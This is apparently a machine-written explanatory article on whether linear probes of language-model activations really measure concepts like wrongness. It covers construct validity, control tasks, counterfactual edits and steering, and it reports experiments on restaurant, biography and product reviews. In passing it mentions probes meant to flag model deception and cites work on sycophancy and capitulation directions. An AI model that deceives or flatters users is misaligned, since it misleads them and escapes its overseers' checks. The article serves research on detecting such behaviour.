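# Testing whether probes measure moral and aesthetic concepts: minimal pairs, counterfactual edits and causal interventions

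## What a probe's score can and cannot show

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from the internal activations of a neural network. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries about its input, and some hope to use them to flag deception or other bad behaviour while a model runs. The first linear probes predicted image classes, and computational linguists soon trained others on parts of speech and sentence structure. Newer targets include truth, moral wrongness and beauty. A probe for wrongness gives a sentence a score, and its makers take that score as a measure of how wrong the network represents the act to be. Their usual evidence is high accuracy on labelled examples, which is weak evidence for reasons psychologists worked out in the 1950s in debates about personality tests.

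### From activations to a score

A language model breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called activations for each token, and each list usually contains thousands of numbers. To get a single list for a whole sentence, researchers use the last token's list or average the lists for all the tokens. Here, *h* denotes that single list.

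Now take two sentences: "The clerk found a wallet and returned it" and "The clerk found a wallet and kept it." A person labels the first 0, for not wrong, and the second 1, for wrong. With enough labelled sentences one can fit a linear probe by logistic regression. The probe has one weight for each number in *h*, collected in a vector *w*, and a constant *b*:

s(h) = w · h + b

P(wrong | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(h)))

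Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that the probability is high for sentences labeled 1 and low for the others. A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, and a score of −2 corresponds to 0.12. The vector *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the score is higher the further *h* lies along it.

A cruder method needs no fitting. It takes the average activation of the wrong sentences (μ₁), subtracts the average of the others (μ₀) to get θ = μ₁ − μ₀, and scores a sentence as θ · h. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, point out that with matched pairs the subtraction cancels whatever the two members share. Here, the clerk, the wallet and the finding cancel. Everything that differs remains, including both the wrongness and the difference between the verbs "kept" and "returned" themselves.

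Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions on the same data. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), describe a network that represents truth along one direction and another feature along a second direction that is not at right angles to the first. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the classes, so its weights tilt away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the other feature. The difference of means points along the truth direction, provided the other feature is balanced across the classes. Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods were about equally accurate, but the difference-of-means direction had more influence on the model's output.

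Some work relies more on a probe's direction than on its score. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) treats the weight vectors of moral probes as geometric objects and infers from them how moral concepts relate to one another. If a weight vector mixes wrongness with something else, every inference drawn from it reflects both.

### Why accuracy cannot identify the concept

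The standard measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. AUROC or a similar measure is usually used to report decodability, which is how well the probe predicts labels it has not seen.

Klein (2026) argues in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that no such number can identify the concept. Let T be the target, with T = 1 when the act is wrong. Let N be a correlate, a different attribute that tends to occur with the target, such as N = 1 when the sentence has an unpleasant tone. Compare a score of the target alone, s1 = T, with one that also includes some tone, s2 = T + 0.5N.

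| The clerk… | T | N | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| returned a wallet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| returned a filthy, stinking wallet | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| kept a wallet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| kept a filthy, stinking wallet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Under s2, every wrong act scores at least 1 and every innocent act at most 0.5. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, and with a threshold of 0.75 both classify every sentence correctly. A larger test set would not distinguish the two scores. But adding "filthy, stinking" to the first sentence leaves s1 unchanged and raises s2 by half as much as theft would.

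The problem is worse when tone and wrongness are correlated in the test data. Suppose 90% of the wrong acts have an unpleasant tone and 90% of the innocent ones do not. The score T + 1.5N, where T marks wrongness and N marks unpleasant tone, gives tone more weight than wrongness. It misranks a pair only when a pleasantly worded wrong act (score 1) is compared with an unpleasantly worded innocent one (score 1.5), which happens in 1% of comparisons, so its AUROC is 0.99. A score based on tone alone still reaches 0.90.

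Real probes can end up with such a mixture in two ways. Suppose the network adds a vector *u* to the activations when the act is wrong and a vector *v* when the tone is unpleasant. With the 90% correlation in the training data, the difference of means is u + (0.9 − 0.1)v, or u + 0.8v, so the probe's direction includes tone. Balanced training data remove the *v* term and leave θ = u. But an unpleasant tone still adds *v* to the activations and so changes the score by u · v, which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. Klein found signs of both problems in real models, and in the worst setting, editing only the correlate moved some scores most of the way from one class to the other.

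### Construct validity

Psychologists had the same problem with questionnaires, because nobody can check an anxiety score against a person's true level of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that when no available criterion fully defines a quality, the tester has to defend an interpretation of the score. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports that interpretation.

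"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives an invented example in which a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might instead measure academic ambition. The test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which supports the anxiety interpretation. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, which makes it hard to maintain that it measures ambition.

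Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, required two kinds of evidence that a test measures the intended trait. Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is the absence of agreement with measures of other traits, and they insisted that correlations with those measures can be too high. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that they cite, classmates' ratings of a child's honesty correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the child's courtesy, but only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The ratings apparently recorded a general good opinion of the child, which a check of their stability alone would not have revealed.

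The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), added that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. He said an interpretation can fail because the test is too narrow, as when a probe for wrongness trained only on thefts misses broken promises, or because it is too broad and picks up variation unrelated to the concept, as s2 does. Lin's *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027) applies a stricter view to language models, in which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. For a moral probe, the first condition is a substantial claim about the network that the probe's accuracy does not establish.

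The table below restates the demands as questions about the wallet probe. The first two rows require convergent evidence, and the other three require discriminant evidence.

| Question | T | T + 0.5N | T + 1.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well does the score rank wrong above innocent acts, with the 90% correlation? (AUROC) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| How far does it rise when "returned" becomes "kept"? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
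| Among innocent acts alone, how well does it rank unpleasant above pleasant tone? (AUROC) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Where tone and wrongness disagree, how well does it rank wrong above innocent acts? (AUROC) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| How far does it move when only the tone changes? | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

All three scores look nearly identical on the convergent questions. The check on disagreeing cases identifies the worst score but not s2, which depends on tone too weakly to reverse a ranking. Testing whether a score varies with the correlate while the target is held fixed identifies both, but only the last question measures the dependence in units that can be compared with a real change in the target.

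Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, proposed that researchers publish a "Validity Card" with any measure built on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text much as activations do. The card has five parts: stability under small changes of method, convergent evidence, discriminant evidence together with a check that the score adds information beyond the correlates, separation of agreed high and low cases, and prediction of outside outcomes. They ask for at least the stability and discriminant parts. They also coded 17 influential papers that measure social concepts such as bias, and found that none had fully shown discriminant validity and eleven had partly shown it. No independent second rater checked the coding, so the counts are rough, but the finding that full evidence is rare among these papers could withstand some errors.

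Their worked example shows how hard the discriminant part can be to interpret. They built a score for gratitude in short online comments, and word-based topic features alone accounted for 78% of its variation. This overlap doesn't necessarily count against the score, because people express gratitude by writing "thanks", and a topic feature that picks up the word is close to the target even though it is classed as a correlate. Adding the score to the correlates also improved the prediction of human labels, from an AUROC of 0.966 to 0.983.

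### Control tasks

A probe might also learn the task by itself, using the activations only to identify each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for this. The real task was part-of-speech tagging from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary was given one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe can do well only by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

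A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the second could have memorised nearly everything. Results like these are a good argument for keeping probes linear. Later papers often use a simpler, related method, which is to shuffle the labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which tested tracking whether a count is odd or even, probes with shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline, while the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate.

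*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes the random-tag control for assuming that activations can't help a probe predict random labels. The paper applied the control to a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, although other evidence in the paper suggested otherwise.

The larger problem for a moral probe is that control tasks test whether it is memorising, not which attribute it reads. In the wallet example, random labels break the link with tone as well as the link with wrongness. A probe that reads tone will therefore do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, just as a probe that reads wrongness would. Because both probes would show high selectivity, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far in taking high selectivity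 to mean that the activations really encode the target property.

### Four tests

Finding out which attribute it is takes some way of pulling the target and its correlates apart. Researchers have four.

A **minimal pair** is two inputs as alike as possible except in the attribute being tested, like the two wallet sentences. If the probe ranks them correctly, it cannot be relying on anything they share, such as topic or length, but it could still be relying on something else that differs between them. In moral pairs, the word that changes is often loaded. Good designs add cases where the obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer. Bajwa and Poesio's data for sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, include replies in which the user was right and the model agreed honestly. These make up 29% of the negative examples, and a probe that detects only agreement misclassifies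 them.

A **counterfactual edit** rewrites an existing text so that only one attribute changes. Changing "returned" to "kept" edits the target, and gives convergent evidence if the score rises as it should. Adding "filthy, stinking" edits only the correlate, so it should not raise the score, and gives discriminant evidence if it doesn't. Any rewrite changes the activations slightly, so Klein compares these score changes with those from placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and so change neither attribute. Replacing "clerk" with "cashier" would be one example. The method's weakness is that a rewrite meant to change only the tone may also change the meaning.

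A transfer test scores a probe on **held-out phrasings**, which are wordings or formats that were absent from its training data. For example, a probe trained on short statements might be tested on questions, stories, or the same dilemma told in other words. Lin recounts an experiment in which researchers credited GPT models with human-like preferences in moral dilemmas, but others later reversed many of those preferences by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". That experiment concerned the models' answers, not their activations, but a direction computed from one format could easily encode the format too. Passing a transfer test rules out correlates specific to the old phrasing, but not those that survive rewording, as unpleasant tone usually does.

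**Interventions** change the activations instead of the text, to see whether the model's output changes. They come in three forms.

- Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs: h becomes h + αθ, with α setting the strength. If one adds the wrongness direction while the model reads about the returned wallet, it should become likelier to answer that the clerk did wrong.
- Directional ablation takes a direction out. With û the direction scaled to length 1, h becomes h − (û · h)û, and the sentence no longer has any component along û. A stronger form reverses the component instead of removing it.
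- Activation patching runs the model on both sentences and copies activations from one run into the other. If copying them from the "kept" run at a certain layer turns the verdict on the "returned" sentence, the copied numbers carried the difference.

Interventions can strongly shift a model's judgments in the intended direction. *MURANO* (2026) repeated Marks and Tegmark's truth experiment, in which a model judges statements true or false. Adding the truth direction to false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's verdicts on false and true statements, and subtracting it from true statements closed 98%. The figures in the original experiment were 85% and 97%.

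Interventions can also have no effect even when the probe scores well above chance. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated directions that predict whether a model will give way and change its answer. Removing a direction with a probe score of 0.632, well above chance, changed no behaviour, and nor did removing one at 0.710. Only removing the best, at 0.778, had an effect, cutting the changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls the extreme case "dead weight", meaning a direction that gets a large weight in the probe although swapping its value between inputs leaves the output unchanged. A null result is also ambiguous, since the network may hold the same information along a second direction that the ablation didn't touch.

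Any sufficiently large change to a model's activations will change what it writes, so a steering result needs a comparison. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a random direction and a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels, both applied at the same layer with the same strength. The best direction for detecting a concept is not always the best for steering. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression worked better for detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means worked better for steering. For sycophancy, the order was reversed.

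Even when steering clearly works, it doesn't settle what the direction should be called. Steering along u + 0.8v adds both wrongness and unpleasant tone. If the model then condemns the clerk, the direction affects its verdicts, but the experiment has not shown which of the two components caused the condemnation.

### Why moral and aesthetic concepts are harder

Whether a subject is singular or plural is easy to probe for, because competent speakers agree on the answer and a researcher can vary sentence length, topic and vocabulary while holding it fixed. Wrongness is harder to isolate, because descriptions of wrong acts tend to contain loaded words like "cruel", have an unhappy tone, report that somebody got hurt, and cluster in topics such as crime and money. Similarly, photographs that people call beautiful tend to be sharp and saturated, and many show sunsets. To balance a data set against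 five yes-or-no correlates at once, a researcher must fill 32 combinations for each label, and some of these rarely occur naturally.

It is also unclear what should count as a correlate of a concept rather than part of it. Messick called this "a tricky and contentious issue" for tests in general, and philosophers disagree about it in ethics. Some hold that judging an act wrong partly consists in having negative feelings about it. On their view, a probe that responds to disgust may be measuring part of the concept.

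Noise in human ratings limits how well any probe can agree with them. If two independent rounds of ratings correlate at 0.5, even a perfect measure of the underlying quality would correlate with either round at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Averaging over more raters reduces this noise but not a bias that the raters share. Li and colleagues give the example of a toxicity classifier for which part of the agreement with human labels comes from dialect rather than toxicity, because both the classifier and the raters mark African American dialect as toxic.

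Some disagreements about what a probe measures come from different definitions of the concept, not from error. Cronbach and Meehl imagined two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Such cases are common with moral labels. Suppose a probe for wrongness gives high scores to acts that are disgusting but harm nobody. Someone who thinks such acts are wrong will conclude that the probe works properly, while someone who thinks only harm is wrong will conclude that it detects disgust.

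## Editing a text so that only the correlate changes

People argue far less about whether a restaurant reviewer liked the service than about whether an act was wrong. Service also has an obvious correlate in food, since diners who liked one usually liked the other. Klein used this pair and three others to measure how much a correlate affects the scores of probes that all look equally accurate. The central experiment rewrites a review's remarks about food, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how far the "service" score moves.

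### Four pairs of target and correlate

| Texts | Target | Correlate | How they go together in the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | good or bad service | good or bad food | the two opinions match in roughly three quarters of reviews |
| Short biographies | surgeon or nurse | man or woman | 85% of surgeons are men, 91% of nurses are women |
| Amazon product reviews | negative or positive opinion | a negation word, such as "not" or "never" | in 64% of negative and 30% of positive reviews |
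| Amazon product reviews | negative or positive opinion | a first-person word, such as "I" or "my" | in 66% of negative and 68% of positive reviews |

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) had used the biographies to study gender bias in software that classifies people by occupation. The two Amazon rows compare negation, which naturally goes with complaints, with first-person wording, which doesn't. If probes pick up only natural associations, first-person wording should not affect their results.

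Klein controlled the strength of each association by choosing which texts went into the training sample. At a training correlation of 0.5, half of both the good-service and bad-service reviews praise the food, so opinions of the food don't help predict opinions of the service. At 0.7 and 0.9 the two opinions match in 70% and 90% of reviews. A correlation of 0.9 is close to the natural level for the biographies, somewhat above it for the restaurant reviews, and entirely artificial for first-person wording.

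The activations came from two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and were averaged over the tokens of each text at seven depths. Klein fitted three ordinary kinds of probe to them: the difference of means, logistic regression with five strengths of penalty on large weights, and partial least squares, which builds its direction from a few components that vary together with the label. These three kinds gave ten versions at each depth, or 70 probes for each pair on each model. A fourth kind first erases the correlate from the activations. Klein fitted every probe on three samples of 2,000 texts.

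### The measures

Decodability is the usual AUROC for the target, measured on test texts with the same correlation as the training texts. This inflates the scores of probes trained on correlated data. On Qwen, the best probe for service reached 0.924 when food did not predict service and 0.966 when their correlation was 0.9, because the probe could then use food to predict service.

Leakage measures how well the score ranks the correlate when the target is fixed. In the review example, we compute the AUROC with which the service score ranks good food above bad food, once among the good-service reviews and once among the bad-service reviews. Leakage is the average distance of these two AUROCs from 0.5. If they are 0.80 and 0.70, the leakage is (0.30 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.25. Zero means the AUROCs show no dependence on food quality, and 0.5 is the maximum.

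The conflict test computes the AUROC for service using only reviews in which food and service disagree. A result below 0.5 means that the food opinion outweighs the service opinion in the score. Klein treats the test as a stress test, because a score that responded only to *bad* food would pass it perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) used a similar idea earlier in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They compared a classifier's accuracy on such minority cases with that of a "clean" classifier, trained on data in which the correlate never varied. In a synthetic task where they could also edit the correlate directly, this measure of reliance on the correlate had a correlation of 0.83 with the measure based on edits. This gives some reason to hope that a test without edits can substitute for one with edits.

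Leakage and conflict still compare different reviews by different people, and reviews that praise the food may differ from the others in price, length or enthusiasm. An edit keeps the rest of the review fixed. For each edit of the correlate, Klein takes the change in score, counts it as positive if it goes the way the training correlation would push it, and divides the average by the gap between the classes:

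correlate shift = average signed change in score / (average score with good service − average score with bad service)

Klein computes the gap on texts in which food and service are uncorrelated, so that the food opinion doesn't inflate it. A correlate shift of 0 means no net movement, and a shift of 1 means that changing the food moves the score as far as changing the service class does. The target shift, which should be near 1, is the same quantity for edits that change the service and leave the food alone.

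The table gives a worked example. Its first two reviews come from the restaurant data, but the last two reviews and all the scores are invented. The good-service reviews are assumed to average 2.0 and the bad-service reviews −2.0, a gap of 4.0.

| Review | Score | Change | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food was average, but the service was terrible. | −1.8 | | |
| The food was above average, but the service was terrible. | 0.7 | +2.5 | 0.63 |
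| The food was average, but the service was wonderful. | 2.1 | +3.9 | 0.98 |
| The food was average, though the service was terrible. | −2.0 | −0.2 | −0.05 |

The probe responds properly to the service edit in the third row. But adding one word about the food moves the score past the midpoint between the classes, so the probe labels terrible service as good. The last row is a placebo edit, which changes neither opinion, and it moves the score only slightly.

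Averaging signed changes can hide the score's dependence on food. If one food edit raises the score by 0.3 of the gap and another lowers it by 0.3, the average is zero although the score depends on food in both reviews. Klein therefore also reports the average absolute change. The placebo edits are the baseline for this second figure.

### Writing and checking the edits

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews and paid crowd workers 25 cents an edit to change one aspect of the dining experience (food, service, ambiance or noise) while holding the rest constant. This produced 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each aspect of every text, and the majority label matched the goal of the edit in 99% of cases. Abraham and colleagues originally built the dataset to test methods for explaining a classifier's output, by comparing each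 explanation with how the output actually changed when a concept changed. Most of the methods did no better than a crude baseline that looked up another review with the right labels.

For the other three pairs, Klein used a language model, gpt-oss-120b. In the biographies, it swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and the first name. In the Amazon reviews, it proposed replacements for single phrases, and a program applied them by exact match so that nothing else could change. One edit removed a negation by changing "I had not received" to "I had failed to receive". Another added an "I" by changing "Received this book promptly" to begin with "I received". The model could also return no edit, which it did most often when a review had no natural place for an "I".

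Two language models, gpt-oss-120b again and one from the Qwen family, judged every pair of texts. Klein showed them the two texts in random order without saying which was the edit or what it should have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both models found the target unchanged and the correlate changed, with no other major change of meaning and no loss of fluency. For Amazon, Klein used a word list to check whether the correlate had changed, and the judges also had to find the strength of the opinion unchanged. The judges accepted 93% of the gender edits, 68% of the first-person edits, 58% of the negation edits and 41% of the food edits.

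Using gpt-oss-120b to judge its own edits is a weakness, and the two judges agreed with each other only poorly to moderately. One of Klein's two checks compared the judges with workers' labels on 529 restaurant pairs, which deliberately included 89 failed edits. In 92% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of workers on whether an aspect had changed, about as often as one worker agrees with the other four. Requiring both judges' approval removed 84% of the failed edits and raised the share of correct ones from 83% to 94%, but it also removed half of the correct edits.

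The other check planted errors in edits that both judges had already accepted. When Klein reversed the opinion in an Amazon review, both judges accepted the result in only 6 to 8% of cases, and they never both accepted a changed occupation. When the planted phrase made an opinion stronger or milder, gpt-oss-120b accepted 58 to 68% of the edits, and both judges accepted 16 to 18%. So the filter catches reversals well, but it relies mostly on the Qwen judge to catch changes in the intensity of an opinion.

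*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, in which Claude Sonnet judges each rewrite and Claude Opus gets one attempt to repair each failure. The judge is told which text is the rewrite and what the edit was meant to achieve. Klein's blind comparison is safer, because a judge that is told the goal may be too quick to conclude that the rewrite achieved it.

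### How far the scores moved

At a training correlation of 0.9, 37 of Qwen's 70 ordinary probes for service came within 0.01 of the best AUROC. Nine of them also met a stricter test of equivalence, with the 90% confidence interval for the difference wholly inside ±0.01. When only the food opinion changed, the scores of those nine moved by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap between good and bad service. The scores of the eight equivalent probes on Gemma moved by 0.25 to 0.63 of the gap. Accuracy would have given no grounds for choosing among these probes.

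The next table gives the range of correlate shifts among all ordinary probes within 0.01 of the best, for each training correlation.

| Target and correlate | Model | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| | Gemma | −0.10 to 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.26 to 0.72 |
| Occupation, gender | Qwen | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
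| | Gemma | −0.08 to 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment, negation | Qwen | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| | Gemma | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Sentiment, first person | Qwen | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| | Gemma | −0.01 to 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.31 |

The shift grows with the training correlation in every row, and the food effect is far larger than the rest. The food effect also has the least evidence behind it, because only 86 food edits passed both judges. Over all 210 food edits, the ranges at a training correlation of 0.9 were even higher, up to 1.15 on Qwen, presumably in part because some of the rejected edits had also changed the service opinion. The filter hardly affected the order of the probes, so the evidence that equally accurate probes differ is stronger than the evidence for any particular size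 of difference. For comparison, the median change under placebo edits was between 0.01 and 0.06.

Editing only the service would not have revealed that some of these near-best service probes also respond to food. All of them responded fully to service edits, with target shifts between 0.84 and 1.19, but their food shifts ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. The conflict test did expose the problem, with near-best probes on Qwen at 0.9 scoring between 0.44 and 0.69. The lowest-scoring probe had an AUROC of about 0.96, yet it ranked good food with bad service above good service with bad food more often than not.

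The probes learned to use first-person wording at least as readily as negation, even though only negation is related to sentiment in ordinary reviews, because the training sample linked first-person wording to the label. At a correlation of 0.9, the median shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Part of that difference arises because removing a negation can sharpen an opinion ("not good" becomes "bad"), so the negation shift is below zero with balanced training. The rise from balanced training was 0.11 to 0.16 for first person and 0.09 to 0.11 for negation.

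Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can use the correlate even when the target's own features already allow 100% accuracy. Logistic regression trained for long enough on perfectly separable data finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. If the correlate agrees with the label on the few examples nearest the boundary, giving it some weight widens the margin, so the probe will use it.

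Balanced training removed most of the systematic effect, as the column for 0.5 shows. Some effect remained for Qwen on the restaurant reviews, where the median signed shift was 0.07 but the median absolute shift was 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits. Some of that difference may reflect the size of the edits, because the placebo edits swapped single words while the crowd workers often rewrote whole clauses.

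Overlap between the service and food directions also leaves some correlate shift, as overlap between wrongness and tone did in the wallet example. If the two vectors are equally long, the correlate shift of a difference-of-means probe with balanced training equals the cosine of the angle between them. In the restaurant reviews, Klein measured cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 between the two directions, which predicted the food shift of the difference-of-means probes to within 0.11 on average. Logistic regression probes can tilt away from the food direction, and the overlap affected them much less. In synthetic data, where Klein could set the angle, increasing the overlap raised the correlate shift of ordinary probes by more than 0.8 but changed their AUROC by at most 0.03.

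Image probes have the same problem. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, on an image classifier. They then trained a second set whose "positive" examples were pictures that the first probes had wrongly flagged, so no training picture contained the object. The second set still averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the object, against 81% for the first. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Some of this loss may have come from the oddness of the edited pictures, such as a horse in a kitchen. But probes trained to respond at the object's own location fell only from 63% to 59%, so most of the loss probably came from reliance on backgrounds.

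### Choosing a probe, and erasing the correlate

A probe's accuracy is not a reliable guide to how sensitive it is to the correlate. In the restaurant reviews, more accurate probes were less sensitive. Across all ordinary probes on Gemma within 0.05 of the best, accuracy and food shift had a rank correlation of −0.61. In the biographies, on the same model, the correlation was +0.38, and the more accurate probes relied more on gender. For a new concept, nobody could know in advance whether more accurate probes would be more or less sensitive to the correlate.

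Klein compared three ways of using development data, texts set aside for this purpose, to choose a probe. Each cell gives the chosen probe's correlate shift on test data at a training correlation of 0.9, first for Qwen and then for Gemma.

| Target and correlate | Highest accuracy | Best conflict result | Best conflict result, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
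| Occupation, gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

Choosing a probe by the conflict test lost at most 0.012 AUROC on average among the ordinary probes, and at most 0.007 when the erased probes were available. The test requires labels for the correlate but no edited texts, so it takes little effort. Choosing the probe with the least leakage worked less consistently and gave slightly worse results for negation.

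The erased probes are logistic regressions fitted after removing two food directions from all the activations. The first direction is the average activation of good-food reviews minus that of bad-food reviews, among good-service reviews only. Service is the same on both sides, so it cancels. The second direction is computed the same way among bad-service reviews. With each method's settings chosen by accuracy, erasure cut the gender shift on Qwen from 0.22 to 0.07 and the food shift from 0.83 to 0.34. The remaining food shift is about a third of the gap, which is still large for a probe meant to ignore food.

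Kumar and colleagues studied another form of erasure, which repeatedly trains a probe for the unwanted attribute and removes the probe's direction. Because the probe also picks up some of the target, each round removes some of the target too. They applied the method to classifiers that didn't use the unwanted attribute, so it should have changed nothing, but on their synthetic task the classifiers ended up guessing at random. Klein's version avoids the worst of this by holding the target fixed and removing only two directions, but it still removes part of the target when the directions overlap. If the cosine between service and food is 0.8, removing the food direction leaves the service vector with 0.6 of its length. In Klein's synthetic data, the erased probe lost up to 0.09 of AUROC as the overlap grew, three times the loss of the ordinary probes.

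Li and colleagues propose using edits to correct a score instead of testing it. Their method is to write a neutral version of each text, removing the target and keeping the rest, and subtract its score from the original's. For the review above, the neutral version would be "The food was average." The food contributes to both scores, so its contribution drops out of the difference. This method needs a trustworthy rewrite of every text to be scored, whereas Klein's method needs rewrites only for the test set.

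### When the edit changes the target

These edits test only the correlates that someone thought to name. A service probe could ignore food and still respond to complaints about price, and no food edit would reveal this. Editing a named correlate can also leave part of it unchanged. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that occupation classifiers still showed gender bias after first names and pronouns were removed, because other words in a biography act as proxies for gender. Klein's gender swaps leave such words in place, so the shifts they produce may understate how much the probes rely on gender.

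An edit can also change too much. Two other language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, read 100 Amazon edits that both judges had accepted. They rated 12 to 22% of the negation edits as wrong, meaning that the opinion, its strength or a fact had changed, or that the text no longer made sense. The rate was 24 to 28% for edits that added a negation. For example, one edit changed "one-of-a-kind" to "not ordinary", which is fainter praise. The small negation shifts in the tables are therefore partly real changes in sentiment, and a perfect probe would not have scored zero.

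People make such mistakes too. One pair in the data of Abraham and colleagues consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The two differ only in whether they express a view of the ambiance, according to the majority labels, yet readers gave the first one star and the second five. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object more generally in *LIBERTy* that human edits only approximate what the same person would have written if the meal had gone differently. They instead generate synthetic texts from an explicit causal model, so they can change one concept, hold the random inputs fixed, and regenerate the text. This gives an exact counterfactual, but everything that depends on the changed concept changes too. A discriminant test has to hold the target fixed, so this method would work only where the correlate doesn't influence the target.

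Klein tried a fifth pair but moved it to an appendix because most of the edits failed. The target was toxicity in online comments, and the correlate was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. Toxicity classifiers are known to confuse the two. A baseline model tested in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Both judges accepted only 13% of 762 edits that swapped identity words, and 29% of 400 that changed "Christian" to "Muslim", even though such swaps look like clean edits.

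Replacing a single identity term can change what a comment alleges, as when "gay" becomes "straight" in "the baker discriminated against the gay couple". The judges also disagreed about whether the swaps changed toxicity, the target concept. Of the swaps away from Muslim and LGBTQ terms, the Qwen judge marked 55% as changing toxicity. gpt-oss-120b marked almost none, although it marked 62% as changing the meaning in some other major way.

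Garg and colleagues call such pairs "asymmetric counterfactuals". Their example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first is a common insult. They deal with such pairs by concentrating on comments that are not toxic to begin with, where they expect the asymmetry to be rarer. That rule is of little help in testing a probe for wrongness. Even if the comment about the baker is not abusive, whom he turned away still matters to what he did wrong. If a wrongness score fell after the swap, the probe might be relying on the word "gay", or it might be responding to a real moral difference between the two acts, and we could not tell which from the size of the fall.

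## Moral sentence pairs that differ in one loaded word

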